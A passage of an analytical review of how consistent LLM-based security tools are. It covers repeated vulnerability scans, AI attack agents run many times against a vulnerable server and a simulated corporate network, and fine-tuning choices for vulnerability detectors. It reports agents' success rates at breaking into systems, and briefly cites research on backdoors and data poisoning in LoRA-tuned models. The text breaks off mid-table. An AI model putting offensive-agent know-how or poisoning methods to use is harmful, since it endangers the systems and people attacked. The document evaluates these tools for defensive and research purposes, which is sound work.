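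The researchers sent every request ten times at temperature 0 with the same seed and calculated precision, recall and F1 for each repetition. They then used bootstrapping to put an interval around the average. They drew many random samples from the ten scores, allowing repeats within each sample, and averaged each one. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these averages.

For extraction, Mezzi and colleagues report that no interval was wider than 0.02, although their table contains one that runs from 0.71 to 0.74. For generation, the widest interval was 0.06 (0.19 to 0.25), for Gemini's recall of the vulnerabilities that a group exploits. The smaller test set for generation may account for some of the difference. The researchers set aside 30% of their data for testing, about 105 reports but only about 26 groups, so one changed answer moves the average further in the generation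 task.

They conclude that the models are inconsistent, because they count only an interval of zero width as perfect consistency. The intervals are narrower than the variation a user would encounter, so a tool whose F1 moves by 0.02 may be less steady in daily use than it looks.

The intervals describe the average of ten runs, while an analyst usually runs a tool once. If each bootstrap sample contains ten scores, as is usual, the scores of single runs spread about three times as widely as the interval, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2. With an interval 0.02 wide, nine out of ten single runs would then fall within a range of about 0.06.

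Answers on single reports can also change between runs even when the interval is narrow. Suppose a model has to name the group behind the attack in each of 100 reports. It is always right on 70, always wrong on 10, and right half the time on each of the other 20. Its average accuracy is 0.80, and the interval from ten runs would be about 0.02 wide, as in the study. Yet from one run to the next, an average of 10 of the 100 answers would switch between right and wrong, about 5 in each direction. These changes mostly cancel out in the total, as they did for Qwen 3.5 in the web study by Neef and colleagues.

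Mezzi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an analyst who asks twice which vulnerability a report describes, gets two different CVE numbers, and doesn't know which one to patch. They publish no agreement rate for single reports, so their results do not show how often this happens. They acknowledge that ten repetitions are few for bootstrapping, but say that more would have made the experiment too expensive for others to reproduce.

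Some scores were low even though they varied little between runs. When GPT-4o had labelled examples in its prompt, the interval for its precision in identifying how the attackers got in was 0.42 to 0.43, so more than half of what it reported in this category was wrong.

### Findings that return and findings that appear once

Snyk's VulnBench JS 1.0, published in June 2026, tracks individual findings across repeated scans. Five configurations of Anthropic's Claude scanned each of ten small JavaScript web applications five times, for a total of 250 scans. All configurations ran through the coding agent Claude Code with the same prompt.

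The reference set of 44 findings came from a static analyser that Snyk sells. A matched finding therefore agrees with Snyk's product, and an unmatched finding may be a false alarm or a real flaw that the analyser missed.

With each configuration counted separately, the models reported 158 different findings that matched the reference set and 161 that did not. Of the matching findings, 134 (85%) appeared in all five scans. Of the others, 80 appeared in only one scan, 59 in two to four, and 22 in all five. In the table, "Medium", "High" and "Max" are effort settings, and F1 measures agreement with the reference set. The counts are recalculated from Snyk's percentages where necessary.

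| Configuration | F1 (standard deviation between runs, in points) | Matched findings seen in all five scans | Unmatched findings | Seen once | Seen in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 75.4% (0.2) | 25 of 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 75.2% (0.3) | 25 of 26 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 68.8% (2.2) | 26 of 35 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 67.4% (0.9) | 29 of 36 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
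| Sonnet 4.6 High | 64.9% (3.5) | 29 of 36 | 54 | 25 | 5 |

The two Opus 4.6 configurations were almost as repeatable as a conventional scanner. Opus 4.7, a newer model at a higher effort setting, was less stable and cost 5.7 times as much per scan as Opus 4.6 Medium. Choosing Opus 4.6 for its stability would mean losing some coverage, because Opus 4.6 found 68% of the reference findings in an average scan, compared with 81% for Sonnet.

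Sonnet 4.6 Medium is another example of how an average can hide differences between runs. Its F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points between runs, but 37 of its 60 unmatched findings appeared in just one of five scans.

Snyk emphasises that half of the unmatched findings appeared only once. A developer who reads a single scan would see a smaller share of these one-off findings, because each appears in only one of the five scans. The 161 unmatched findings appeared 355 times in total, and the one-off findings account for 80 of those appearances, or 23%. An unmatched finding picked at random from one scan would have about a 54% chance of appearing in another scan by the same configuration, compared with at least 95% for a matched finding.

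The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast. A report counted as a match if it named the same type of vulnerability as a reference finding, even if it pointed to a different file or line. But unmatched reports from two scans counted as the same finding only if they agreed on type, file and line. If a model reported the same unmatched problem at line 40 in one scan and line 42 in the next, the scoring would count two one-off findings. Snyk publishes both rules and notes that other ways of grouping the findings would change the percentages.

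Snyk also writes at one point that "true positives were usually stable", which its data don't fully support. The reference set contains flaws that a rule-based analyser recognises, including common patterns such as passwords written into the code. Language models may also detect these patterns easily and report them in every run. Real flaws that require more reasoning could be reported much less consistently, and this benchmark would count them as unmatched findings.

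At least one unmatched finding was probably real. The largest of the ten applications builds a database command by joining text to an identifier, the usual cause of SQL injection. All 25 scans of it reported an SQL injection outside the reference set, which Snyk calls a likely gap in its own product. Nobody checked all 161 unmatched findings, so the benchmark doesn't show how many of the one-off reports a developer could safely ignore.

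### Three scans with 3, 6 and 11 findings

The applications in Snyk's benchmark are small enough for an agent to read completely, but in larger ones it has to choose where to look. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports that three identical scans of one application returned 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. Like Snyk, Semgrep sells a scanner, and its main product is based on static analysis.

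The main experiment ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini once each on 11 open-source Python applications. Semgrep's researchers then scanned three of these applications three times each for a single type of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), which lets users open other people's data by changing an identifier in a request. The three scans of one application, which has about 60,000 lines of Python, produced 3, 6 and 11 findings. The findings for the other two applications also varied between scans. For example, only the first scan of one of them reported a missing permission check in the search function.

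Semgrep does not say which agent it ran repeatedly. It was probably Claude Code, because Codex reported only five IDOR flaws across all 11 applications in the main experiment.

Semgrep also doesn't say how many of the 3, 6 and 11 findings were real. The scan with three findings probably missed several real flaws, because in the main experiment Claude Code reported ten IDOR flaws in the same application and the researchers confirmed all ten. In another of the three applications, none of the seven IDOR flaws that Claude Code reported in the main experiment was real, so the scans there may have differed mostly in which false alarms they reported.

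Semgrep says that inconsistent scan results cause problems even for teams that check every finding. Vulnerability-tracking software often marks a flaw as fixed if the latest scan doesn't report it. When an LLM scanner misses a known flaw once and finds it again the following week, the software closes the first ticket and opens a second one for the same flaw.

Semgrep attributes the variation to how agents handle large amounts of code. Agents retrieve details less reliably as they read more text, and they summarise earlier material to save space, which can drop function names and file paths. Semgrep did not test this explanation, and random differences in which files an agent opens first could have a similar effect.

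Three scans of three applications with models from 2025 are too few to estimate how common such differences are. The observation agrees with the advice in GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, where the company's security researchers recommend running their own LLM-based audit several times on the same code because a second run sometimes gives entirely different results. Semgrep's more recent benchmark, *3.5x more true positives* (2026), lists consistency as one of its four measures but reports figures only for accuracy and cost.

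### A hundred attacks on the same target

Agents that attack systems make more decisions per run than most scanners, so drawing conclusions from a few runs is especially risky. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four models each attacked an isolated server with three deliberately weak services 100 times. The prompt and the program that controlled the agents stayed the same. The table shows how many of each model's 100 runs broke into none, one, two or all three services.

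| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

A single run of Qwen could have produced any of the four outcomes, each with at least an 18% chance. Even with 100 runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Earlier studies of such agents typically ran each model between one and ten times.

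Claude's result is mostly due to Anthropic's servers being overloaded while Erdem collected the data. The control program did not resend requests that failed for this reason. The overload cut short 39 runs, none of which reached all three services. In all 58 runs without an overload error, Claude broke into all three services. An earlier draft of the paper classified the errors as refusals by the model, but Erdem corrected this after checking the full logs.

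The overload also shows the danger of running all repetitions one after another. Claude broke into one of the services in 84% of its first 50 runs and in 54% of its last 50. The usual formulas for repeated runs assume independence, but an outage affects many consecutive runs. Spreading the runs over several days would give a better estimate of what a user can expect.

The settings differed between models, so the study is weak evidence for ranking them. Claude ran at temperature 1.0 because the program did not set a value, while the others ran at 0.3. Qwen received the whole history of its run, but the other three received only the most recent exchanges. The models were also small or already dated when Erdem tested them in March 2026, on only one target. The control program pushed agents to continue when they got stuck, which may have made the outcomes more uniform.

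Different sequences of steps could lead to the same outcome. GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences across its 100 runs, and each of its 56 full successes followed a different one. This would make it hard for a defender to recognise the attack by the order of its steps. For a company that uses such an agent to test its own systems, the sequence matters less than whether the agent finds all three weaknesses, which GPT-4o-mini failed to do in 44 runs.

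### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

Stronger models are given harder tests, which evaluators can repeat fewer times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs agents on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 computers. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

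In its first test of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reported that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. If three attempts reached step 32, the other seven averaged about 18, just past halfway. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts by AISI's count. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

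Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 from about 31% to 83%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The success on the second network is better evidence that the newer version improved. The difference between 2 and 3 successes for GPT-5.5 is too small to be meaningful.

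The counts are more informative about how reliable a single attempt is. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 0.92, and the chance that two attempts both succeed is only 0.07. The high chance of at least one success would help an attacker who can keep trying. A company testing its own network with such an agent should be more concerned about the seven failures, because a single failed attempt would be very weak evidence that the network is secure.

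### Stable errors

A team can repeat a scan to estimate how likely another run is to return the same findings, and so how far to trust a single clean report. Repetition does not show whether a finding is real, and in Snyk's benchmark some of the most stable results were probably wrong.

On the largest project, the one with the probable SQL injection, Claude Opus 4.6 High had the best score of the five configurations, but its F1 was only 40.0% in all five scans. Every scan missed all the path traversal flaws in the reference set. The application handles file attachments in several places. A static analyser routinely lists every place where the same pattern occurs, but Snyk explains that the model found only some representative problems.

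The 40% figure depends on the accuracy of Snyk's reference set, which nobody outside the company has verified. In Snyk's printed example, the application deletes a file whose name it read from its own database. Whether an attacker could exploit this depends on how the application names uploaded files, which the excerpt does not show.

In another project, all five configurations wrongly reported an SQL injection in all 25 scans. The application builds a database command unsafely from user input, but the function that receives the command only writes it to a log and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack.

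The probable SQL injection in the largest project also appeared in 25 of 25 scans. A team that kept only recurring findings would have kept both, and more scans would have given it no reason to doubt the false one. Someone had to read the function to see that it never runs the command.

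## Experiments that change the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it might correct an error that repeating the scan can't fix because the model makes it every time. But fine-tuning also adds settings, and the same base model can turn into very different detectors depending on the training data, the learning rate or the seed.

### LoRA rank and scaling

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, used LoRA to fine-tune Meta's Llama-3.1 8B to label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. They varied LoRA's rank r, which sets the size of the added matrices, and its scaling constant α. They first tried six ranks from 4 to 128, setting α equal to the rank each time to keep the scaling factor α/r at 1, and F1 rose with the rank. They then kept the rank at 16 and tried values of α from 4 to 64. F1 peaked at α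 = 32, a scaling factor of 2.

The paper recommends a high rank if there is enough memory, and an α of twice the rank. The advice on α comes from tests at a single rank, and the ranks were compared at a factor of 1, which turned out not to be the best one. The product BA is a sum of r terms, one for each column of B, so a higher rank can change the weights more even when the factor stays the same. Some of the gain from a higher rank may come from this stronger change. The paper doesn't describe repeating the training with other seeds, so chance may also have affected the curves.

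In a later experiment outside security, *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested ranks from 4 to 512. Performance was good and stable at all of them when the training data were clean, but rank mattered when an attacker had tampered with the data. If the attacker wanted to make the model worse in general, performance dropped sharply below a certain rank. If the attacker planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, high ranks gave less protection. A team that trains its detector on code from public repositories, where strangers can contribute, therefore can't protect itself from both attacks through its choice of rank.

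*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) agrees more closely with the result for Llama-3.1. It fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical dialogues, and the model's scores generally rose with both the rank and α. The paper still recommends a moderate α to limit how much of the training text the model memorises. Memorisation would also concern a company that trains on confidential code. The benefit of a higher rank probably depends on how much the model has to learn for the task.

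### Learning rate, epochs and quantized training

The learning rate may deserve more attention than either of these settings. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3,000 experiments on 22 language and image tasks, in which LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings. It also cites earlier work that suggests setting α to twice the rank, which is consistent with the peak Jiang and colleagues found.

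The two settings interact. For plain gradient descent, He and colleagues show that each training step changes the product of the added matrices by an amount roughly proportional to

η × α/r

where η is the learning rate. A higher α can therefore partly make up for a low learning rate. Jiang and colleagues found their peak at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the best α might be lower at a higher learning rate.

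Three other studies of vulnerability detection also used LoRA: *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), and *Calibration Without Comprehension* by Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026). The table compares their settings with those in Jiang and colleagues' main experiment.

| Study | Rank | α | Factor α/r | Epochs |
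|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 16 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* | 8 | 32 | 4 | Up to 10 |
| Huang and colleagues | 8 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Zibaeirad and Vieira | 16 | 32 | 2 | 1 |

The studies differ by a factor of two in scaling and by up to a factor of ten in the number of epochs. Jiang and colleagues varied only the rank and α, and the other three used one recipe throughout, so none of the four can show how much the learning rate or the number of epochs matters for a detector. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* saves versions of the model during training and keeps the one that does best on a separate validation set, rather than committing to a number of epochs. The version it keeps depends on the measure used, and F1 may favour one that merely flags more code.

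The same study trained all its models with QLoRA, a form of quantized training that saves memory by storing the original weights at lower numerical precision while it trains the added matrices. The study therefore can't show whether the lower precision changes a detector's verdicts. All four studies deal with source code, and a phishing filter or a log analyser might react differently to any of these settings.

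### The random seed

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with the same accuracy but different answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured this by fine-tuning all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model than today's LLMs, five times with different seeds on each of 13 general language tasks. They calculated the average accuracy, its standard deviation, and how often two of the five models gave the same answer to a test item, averaged over all ten pairs.

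One task, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a short text. Two models trained with different seeds gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions, although accuracy averaged 85.1% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points between seeds. A table of average accuracies would not show this disagreement. If a vulnerability detector behaved the same way, retraining it with a new seed would change about 520 of 10,000 verdicts but hardly affect its accuracy.

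On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the models disagreed on 21% of the items, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If someone trained two versions of a model once each on a task like this, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points from the seeds alone, so a 4-point improvement would be weak evidence for a new method.

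The largest standard deviation was 18.2 points, with an average accuracy of 69.6%, on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some runs may have learned the task well while others did little better than guessing. If so, a developer who trained only once could get either kind of model.

Zhou and colleagues use another task, MRPC, to illustrate how a stable average can hide unstable answers. They report an average accuracy of 90.3% and say that two models were both right on only 52.3% of the items. These figures are incompatible, because two models that are each right on about 90% of the items must both be right on at least 80%. The figures for BoolQ and WiC are consistent with each other and support the same conclusion about unstable answers.

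More training data correlated with more consistent answers, but the correlation was only 0.41 and came from 13 tasks. The size of the effect in a modern security tool is uncertain because these tasks were unrelated to security and LoRA changes far fewer weights than full fine-tuning.

The security studies differ in how they handle seeds. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* repeats its experiments and reports average scores, which are more reliable than scores from a single run but don't show which verdicts changed between runs. Zibaeirad and Vieira trained only one model for each combination of base model and dataset, so a low score caused by the seed would look like an effect of the data.

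### The share of vulnerable examples

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama models on five datasets, with very different results. On DiverseVul, where about 4% of the shorter functions are vulnerable, the fine-tuned Llama-2 labelled every function safe, which gave it 96% accuracy and zero recall. When fine-tuned on Devign, where 44% are vulnerable, Llama-2 found 37% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 15% of the safe ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that class balance plays a decisive role.

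The paper's results for a third dataset, BigVul, don't fit this conclusion. Only about 4.5% of BigVul's shorter functions are vulnerable, almost as few as in DiverseVul, but Llama-2 found 82% of the vulnerable ones and had an F1 of 0.87. Something else about the data must account for the difference. The model may have learned a pattern in BigVul that is unrelated to security, though the paper doesn't test this.

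To isolate the effect of class balance, Jiang and colleagues resampled two datasets so that 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the functions were vulnerable, keeping the total at 25,000. F1 and recall rose clearly once the share reached 30%. The researchers recommend more balanced datasets for future studies.

The paper does not specify whether the resampling also changed the test sets. If it did, F1 would have risen even if the detector had not changed. For example, a detector that flags 50% of vulnerable functions and 10% of safe ones has a precision of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.42 on a test set where 10% of the functions are vulnerable. When 50% are vulnerable, its precision rises to 0.83 and its F1 to 0.63.

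Recall doesn't depend on the mix of vulnerable and safe functions in the test set in this way, so the models trained on more balanced data probably did flag more of the vulnerable functions. But they may also have flagged more of the safe ones. In that case, the training would have changed their operating point without making them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

### One base model, opposite tendencies

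Zibaeirad and Vieira tested detectors on code that requires them to make this distinction. Their test set contains 417 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, each with the code before and after the fix. If a flaw involves several related functions, the sample includes them together. Two reviewers checked the samples and removed changes unrelated to security. The set includes 103 pairs from 2025, after the training data of most of the models ends.

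One study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on each of five public datasets, which gave 15 detectors. Four of the datasets contain few vulnerable functions. For three of these, the researchers repeated each vulnerable example 15 to 20 times. They didn't do this for the fourth, LineVul, because their selection of training tasks already balanced the classes.

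Each model's directional bias is the share of vulnerable samples it flags minus the share of patched samples it clears. A model that flags everything has a bias of +100 points, and one that clears everything has −100. A perfect detector and a coin toss both have a bias of zero, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

The table shows Llama-3.1's results on the samples from before 2025. Each figure is an average over two kinds of request, one that names the type of flaw to look for and one that doesn't. Answers without a verdict count as errors.

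| Training data | Share of vulnerable examples | Vulnerable code flagged | Patched code cleared | Directional bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.0% | 70.4% | −41.4 | 49.7% |
| PrimeVul | 4.6% | 1.8% | 94.1% | −92.4 | 47.9% |
| MegaVul | 5.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% | −53.2 | 48.4% |
| LineVul | about 6.5% | 1.6% | 89.7% | −88.1 | 45.6% |
| VDISC | about 6.5% | 92.7% | 6.4% | +86.3 | 49.5% |
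| Devign | 45.5% | 0.0% | 3.7% | −3.7 | 1.8% |

Llama-3.1 labeled almost all code safe when fine-tuned on PrimeVul and almost all code vulnerable when fine-tuned on VDISC. The PrimeVul detector's results on patched code alone would be misleading, because it labeled 94% of the patched versions safe but also nearly all the vulnerable ones. Both detectors were just under 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Results on the 2025 samples were similar.

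A developer can't predict which way a detector will lean, or how strongly, from the share of vulnerable examples in its training data. After the repetition, vulnerable examples made up about half of the training data for both MegaVul and VDISC, but the detector trained on MegaVul leaned strongly towards "safe" and the one trained on VDISC leaned even more strongly towards "vulnerable". Vulnerable examples made up more than 60% of Devign, yet Qwen3-4B trained on it flagged only about 1% of the kernel vulnerabilities and cleared 92% of the patched samples. The base model matters too. Training on VDISC made Llama-3.1 flag almost everything but left both Qwen and DeepSeek biased towards "safe".

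Llama-3.1 trained on Devign gave a verdict for only 4% of the samples and became much worse at identifying the broad family of a flaw. Devign has no labels for the type of weakness, so this detector was trained on only one of the experiment's three tasks. But Qwen trained on the same data answered more than 90% of the requests. The Llama result may come from a failed training run, which a second run with a different seed would have revealed.

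Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that fine-tuning moves a model's threshold without improving its understanding of security, and the accuracy figures support this. Their table contradicts their other conclusion, that the base model's tendency outweighs fine-tuning, because Llama-3.1's bias ranged from −92 to +86 points depending on the training data. All five fine-tuned DeepSeek detectors leaned towards "safe", although Zibaeirad and Vieira write that fine-tuning often strengthened DeepSeek's tendency to flag code. The DeepSeek comparison is unsound in any case, because the untuned model in the table has 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned ones have 32 billion.

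Some of the apparent gains came from fine-tuned models answering more often. The untuned Qwen3-4B gave a verdict for about a third of the samples, so its accuracy was 12%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 40% and 50%, mainly because the detectors gave a verdict almost every time. These verdicts were near random, so a team that has people review unanswered code could be worse off with the fine-tuned detectors.

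Training on VDISC may have produced a narrower improvement. VDISC labels five types of weakness, and detectors trained on it named the exact type 27 to 33 percentage points more often for flaws of those types, but did not improve on other types. On the older samples, the gain is four or five more correct labels out of 15, which is little evidence.

### Fine-tuned detectors still react to the prompt

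The same results show that the prompt still affects a detector's answers after fine-tuning. Without a hint, Qwen3-4B trained on VDISC flagged 45% of the vulnerable samples and cleared 47% of the patched ones. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, it flagged 9% and cleared 85%. Accuracy stayed at about 46 to 47%, so the hint mainly made the detector answer "safe" more often.

The hint made the detector miss more vulnerabilities, even though it always named the right type of flaw and the training had included requests of this form. In the study of WordPress plugins, naming the type helped agents find more of the known vulnerabilities. A team that fine-tunes a model would have to retest its prompts afterwards, including ones that worked well before.

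The training may have taught the models little. Zibaeirad and Vieira report that accuracy stayed near chance even on a balanced sample of the training data. They attribute this to contradictory labels, because public datasets often mark a function as safe only because the fix for a vulnerable function left it unchanged. One epoch at one learning rate may also have been too little training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every detector used the same training settings.

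### Training against patched code or unrelated code

Huang and colleagues varied the safe examples used for fine-tuning. They built two datasets that share 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions but have different sets of 19,418 safe functions. The safe functions are patched versions of vulnerable functions in one dataset and unrelated functions never known to be vulnerable in the other. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested every detector on both.

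Each model was also trained in two ways, once to give only a verdict and once to explain its reasoning. The explanations in the training data came from a stronger model that was given the right answer, the type of flaw and the developer's description of the fix. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B at temperature 0.

| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in the test | Verdict only: vulnerable flagged | Safe flagged | F1 | With reasoning: vulnerable flagged | Safe flagged | F1 |
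|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84% | 23% | 84% | 61% | 27% | 67% |
| Unrelated | Patched | 97% | 94% | 73% | 63% | 60% | 61% |
| Patched | Patched | 72% | 62% | 66% | 49% | 43% | 54% |
| Patched | Unrelated | 77% | 75% | 66% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

The second row shows that the detector also flags almost every patched function, even though its F1 of 84% in the first row looks good. Huang and colleagues call this the Semantic Trap, meaning that the model has learned what vulnerable functions tend to look like but can't detect whether the flaw is still there. A paper that used only the dataset with unrelated code could report the 84% without revealing this problem.

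Such a detector could still help a team decide which functions to review first, because it separates vulnerable functions from unrelated ones fairly well on this kind of data. But it would be useless for confirming a fix, since a developer who repaired a function and scanned it again would almost always get the same warning.

F1 ranks the two detectors wrongly on patched code. The detector trained against unrelated functions scores 73%, and the one trained against patched functions scores 66%. But about 57% of the functions in this test are vulnerable, so flagging every function would also score 73%. Subtracting the share of safe functions flagged from the share of vulnerable functions flagged reverses the ranking. The difference is 10 points for the detector trained against patched functions and 3 points for the other.

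Qwen3-8B therefore learned a little from training on patched versions. The difference was between 5 and 11 points for all five models when they gave only a verdict. On unrelated code, it was close to zero or negative. The models may have learned traits of the patches in this dataset, such as added checks, without learning which functions are vulnerable.

Training with explanations reduced false alarms, mostly because the detectors flagged less code of either kind, patched or vulnerable. The share of patched functions that Qwen3-8B flagged fell from 94% to 60% when the training had used unrelated code, and Huang and colleagues treat this as a significant improvement. The share of vulnerable functions flagged fell almost as much, from 97% to 63%. Across the five models, the difference between the two shares rose from 2–3 percentage points to 3–6.

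The explanations seemed to help more when Huang and colleagues edited the test code without changing what it does, for example by renaming functions or adding comments and code that never runs. F1 fell by 4 to 7 points for detectors that gave only a verdict and by about 1 point at most for those that explained their reasoning. However, the second group started with lower scores, which left less room for a drop.

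Fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B much better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones on the test with unrelated code, but not on the test with patched code. Both the tuned and untuned versions reasoned before they answered. On the test with unrelated code, fine-tuning raised the share of vulnerable functions flagged from 27% to 61%, and the share of safe functions flagged only from 20% to 27%. On the test with patched code, the two shares rose from 28% to 49% and from 25% to 43%, so the model mostly just flagged more functions of both kinds. F1 rose by 30 points on the first test and by 16 on the second, so a higher F1 does not necessarily mean that a model has become much better at telling the two kinds of code apart.

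Patches that changed more code were easier to recognise. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 54% on the most similar pairs and 64% on the least similar. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes are harder for any reader to recognise, including a human expert, and that the overall correlation was weak.

### Test data in the training set

A detector can also score well because its training data included test examples. In *Chasing Shadows* (NDSS 2026), Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured how much this inflates the score. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, holding out 20% of each dataset as a test set. They then trained five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data.

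Adding 20% of the test set to the fine-tuning data raised F1 by between 0.08 and 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as that share increased. Simple memorisation would produce a similar pattern. If a model classifies 60% of new functions correctly and has memorised a fifth of the test set, its accuracy on that set is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.68. The 8-point gain over 60% would disappear when a company ran the model on its own code.

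Leakage may also affect the results of Huang and colleagues. Their two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, but Qwen3-8B trained against unrelated code flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions in the unrelated-code test and 97% in the patched test. The researchers kept each function and its counterpart on the same side of the split, but they don't say whether they reserved the same functions for testing in both datasets. If they split the datasets independently, about 90% of the vulnerable functions in the patched test would have been in the model's training data. A model that flagged 99% of those and 84% of the rest would flag 97.5% overall, close to the reported 97%.

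If this is what happened, the 94% false alarm rate on patched code is probably also too high, because most of these functions would be near copies of code the model had learned to call vulnerable. Huang and colleagues both trained and tested detectors on patched code, which avoids this problem, but these detectors still flagged 46% to 68% of the patched functions when they gave only a verdict.

It is harder to find out whether a model's original training data contained a test set. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 commit messages (developers' descriptions of code changes) from PrimeVul. None of the models completed any of them, even approximately. This makes extensive memorisation unlikely, although a model could benefit from having seen a function without being able to reproduce it.

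A CVE number that appears in both the training and test data is a poor sign of leakage. In the test by Zibaeirad and Vieira, about 60% of the older vulnerabilities share a CVE number with an entry in at least one of the detectors' training datasets, but the detectors did no better on them. One reason is that these datasets often label a different function from the same fix, in which case the detector had never seen the function in the test. The result is only weak evidence that the overlap is harmless, because detectors that stayed near chance on their own training data had memorized little of it.

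## What surveys of research and reports from deployed tools show

The leakage experiment is part of a larger review in which Evertz and colleagues checked published research for nine common flaws. Two of them relate directly to varying answers. Some researchers test only one prompt, and some don't identify their model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work.

### How the review judged 72 papers

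Evertz and colleagues searched papers from 2023 and 2024 at four leading security conferences and four software engineering conferences, using keywords such as "LLM", "GPT" and "prompt", and found more than 1,000 candidates. They kept 72 papers that could not have made their main contribution without a language model. Fifteen of these are about vulnerability detection. More than half study the security of language models themselves, so the review's percentages cover more than tools for defenders.

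Fifteen researchers labelled the papers using shared guidelines. Two of them read each paper independently and then discussed their differences. A larger group settled the 25 of 648 labels that the pairs could not agree on. A flaw counted as "partly present" if it affected only some of a paper's results, and as "likely present" if the evidence for it was strong but indirect.

Agreement between the reviewers was moderate, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Other reviewers might therefore have reached somewhat different percentages.

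### Single prompts and unidentified models

The reviewers found the flaw they call prompt sensitivity in 23 of the 72 papers (31.9%). It was fully present in 13 papers, partly present in 5 and likely present in 5. Only 5 of the 23 papers discuss it.

The 31.9% figure reflects how researchers set up their tests, not how much another prompt would have changed their results. Under the guidelines of Evertz and colleagues, a paper has this flaw if it uses one prompt for every model without justifying the choice or trying variations, or if its prompt is too generic for the task. A paper can therefore get this label even if its conclusions would hold under any rewording of the prompt.

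The guidelines exempt classifiers that take code as input without an instruction. Papers on such classifiers still count towards the total of 72, so the share among papers that use prompts is probably higher than 31.9%.

Insufficient model identification was much more common, present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in another 9. None of these papers discussed it. For a hosted model, the guidelines require papers to state the exact snapshot and whether the researchers used the programming interface or the website. For a downloaded model, they require the exact version of the file and its quantization level, the number of bits used to store each weight.

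A paper gets the label if it omits even one detail, so the 73.6% includes papers that left out only the quantization level as well as papers that named their model only as "GPT-4". Reporting may have improved since 2024, but *PromptAudit*, a 2026 paper, identifies a model as "mistral:latest" and would probably get the same label.

### How much the model version can matter

Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a hate speech detector to find out what differences can go unnoticed when a paper omits the model's version number. The original paper had identified the model only as GPT-4. The detector asks the model a series of guiding questions about a tweet before deciding whether it is hateful. They tested it on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the attack on the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

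The table shows the results for three versions. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Version | Recall | Precision | Hateful tweets missed (of 156) | False alarms (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82.1% | 87.1% | 28 | 19 |
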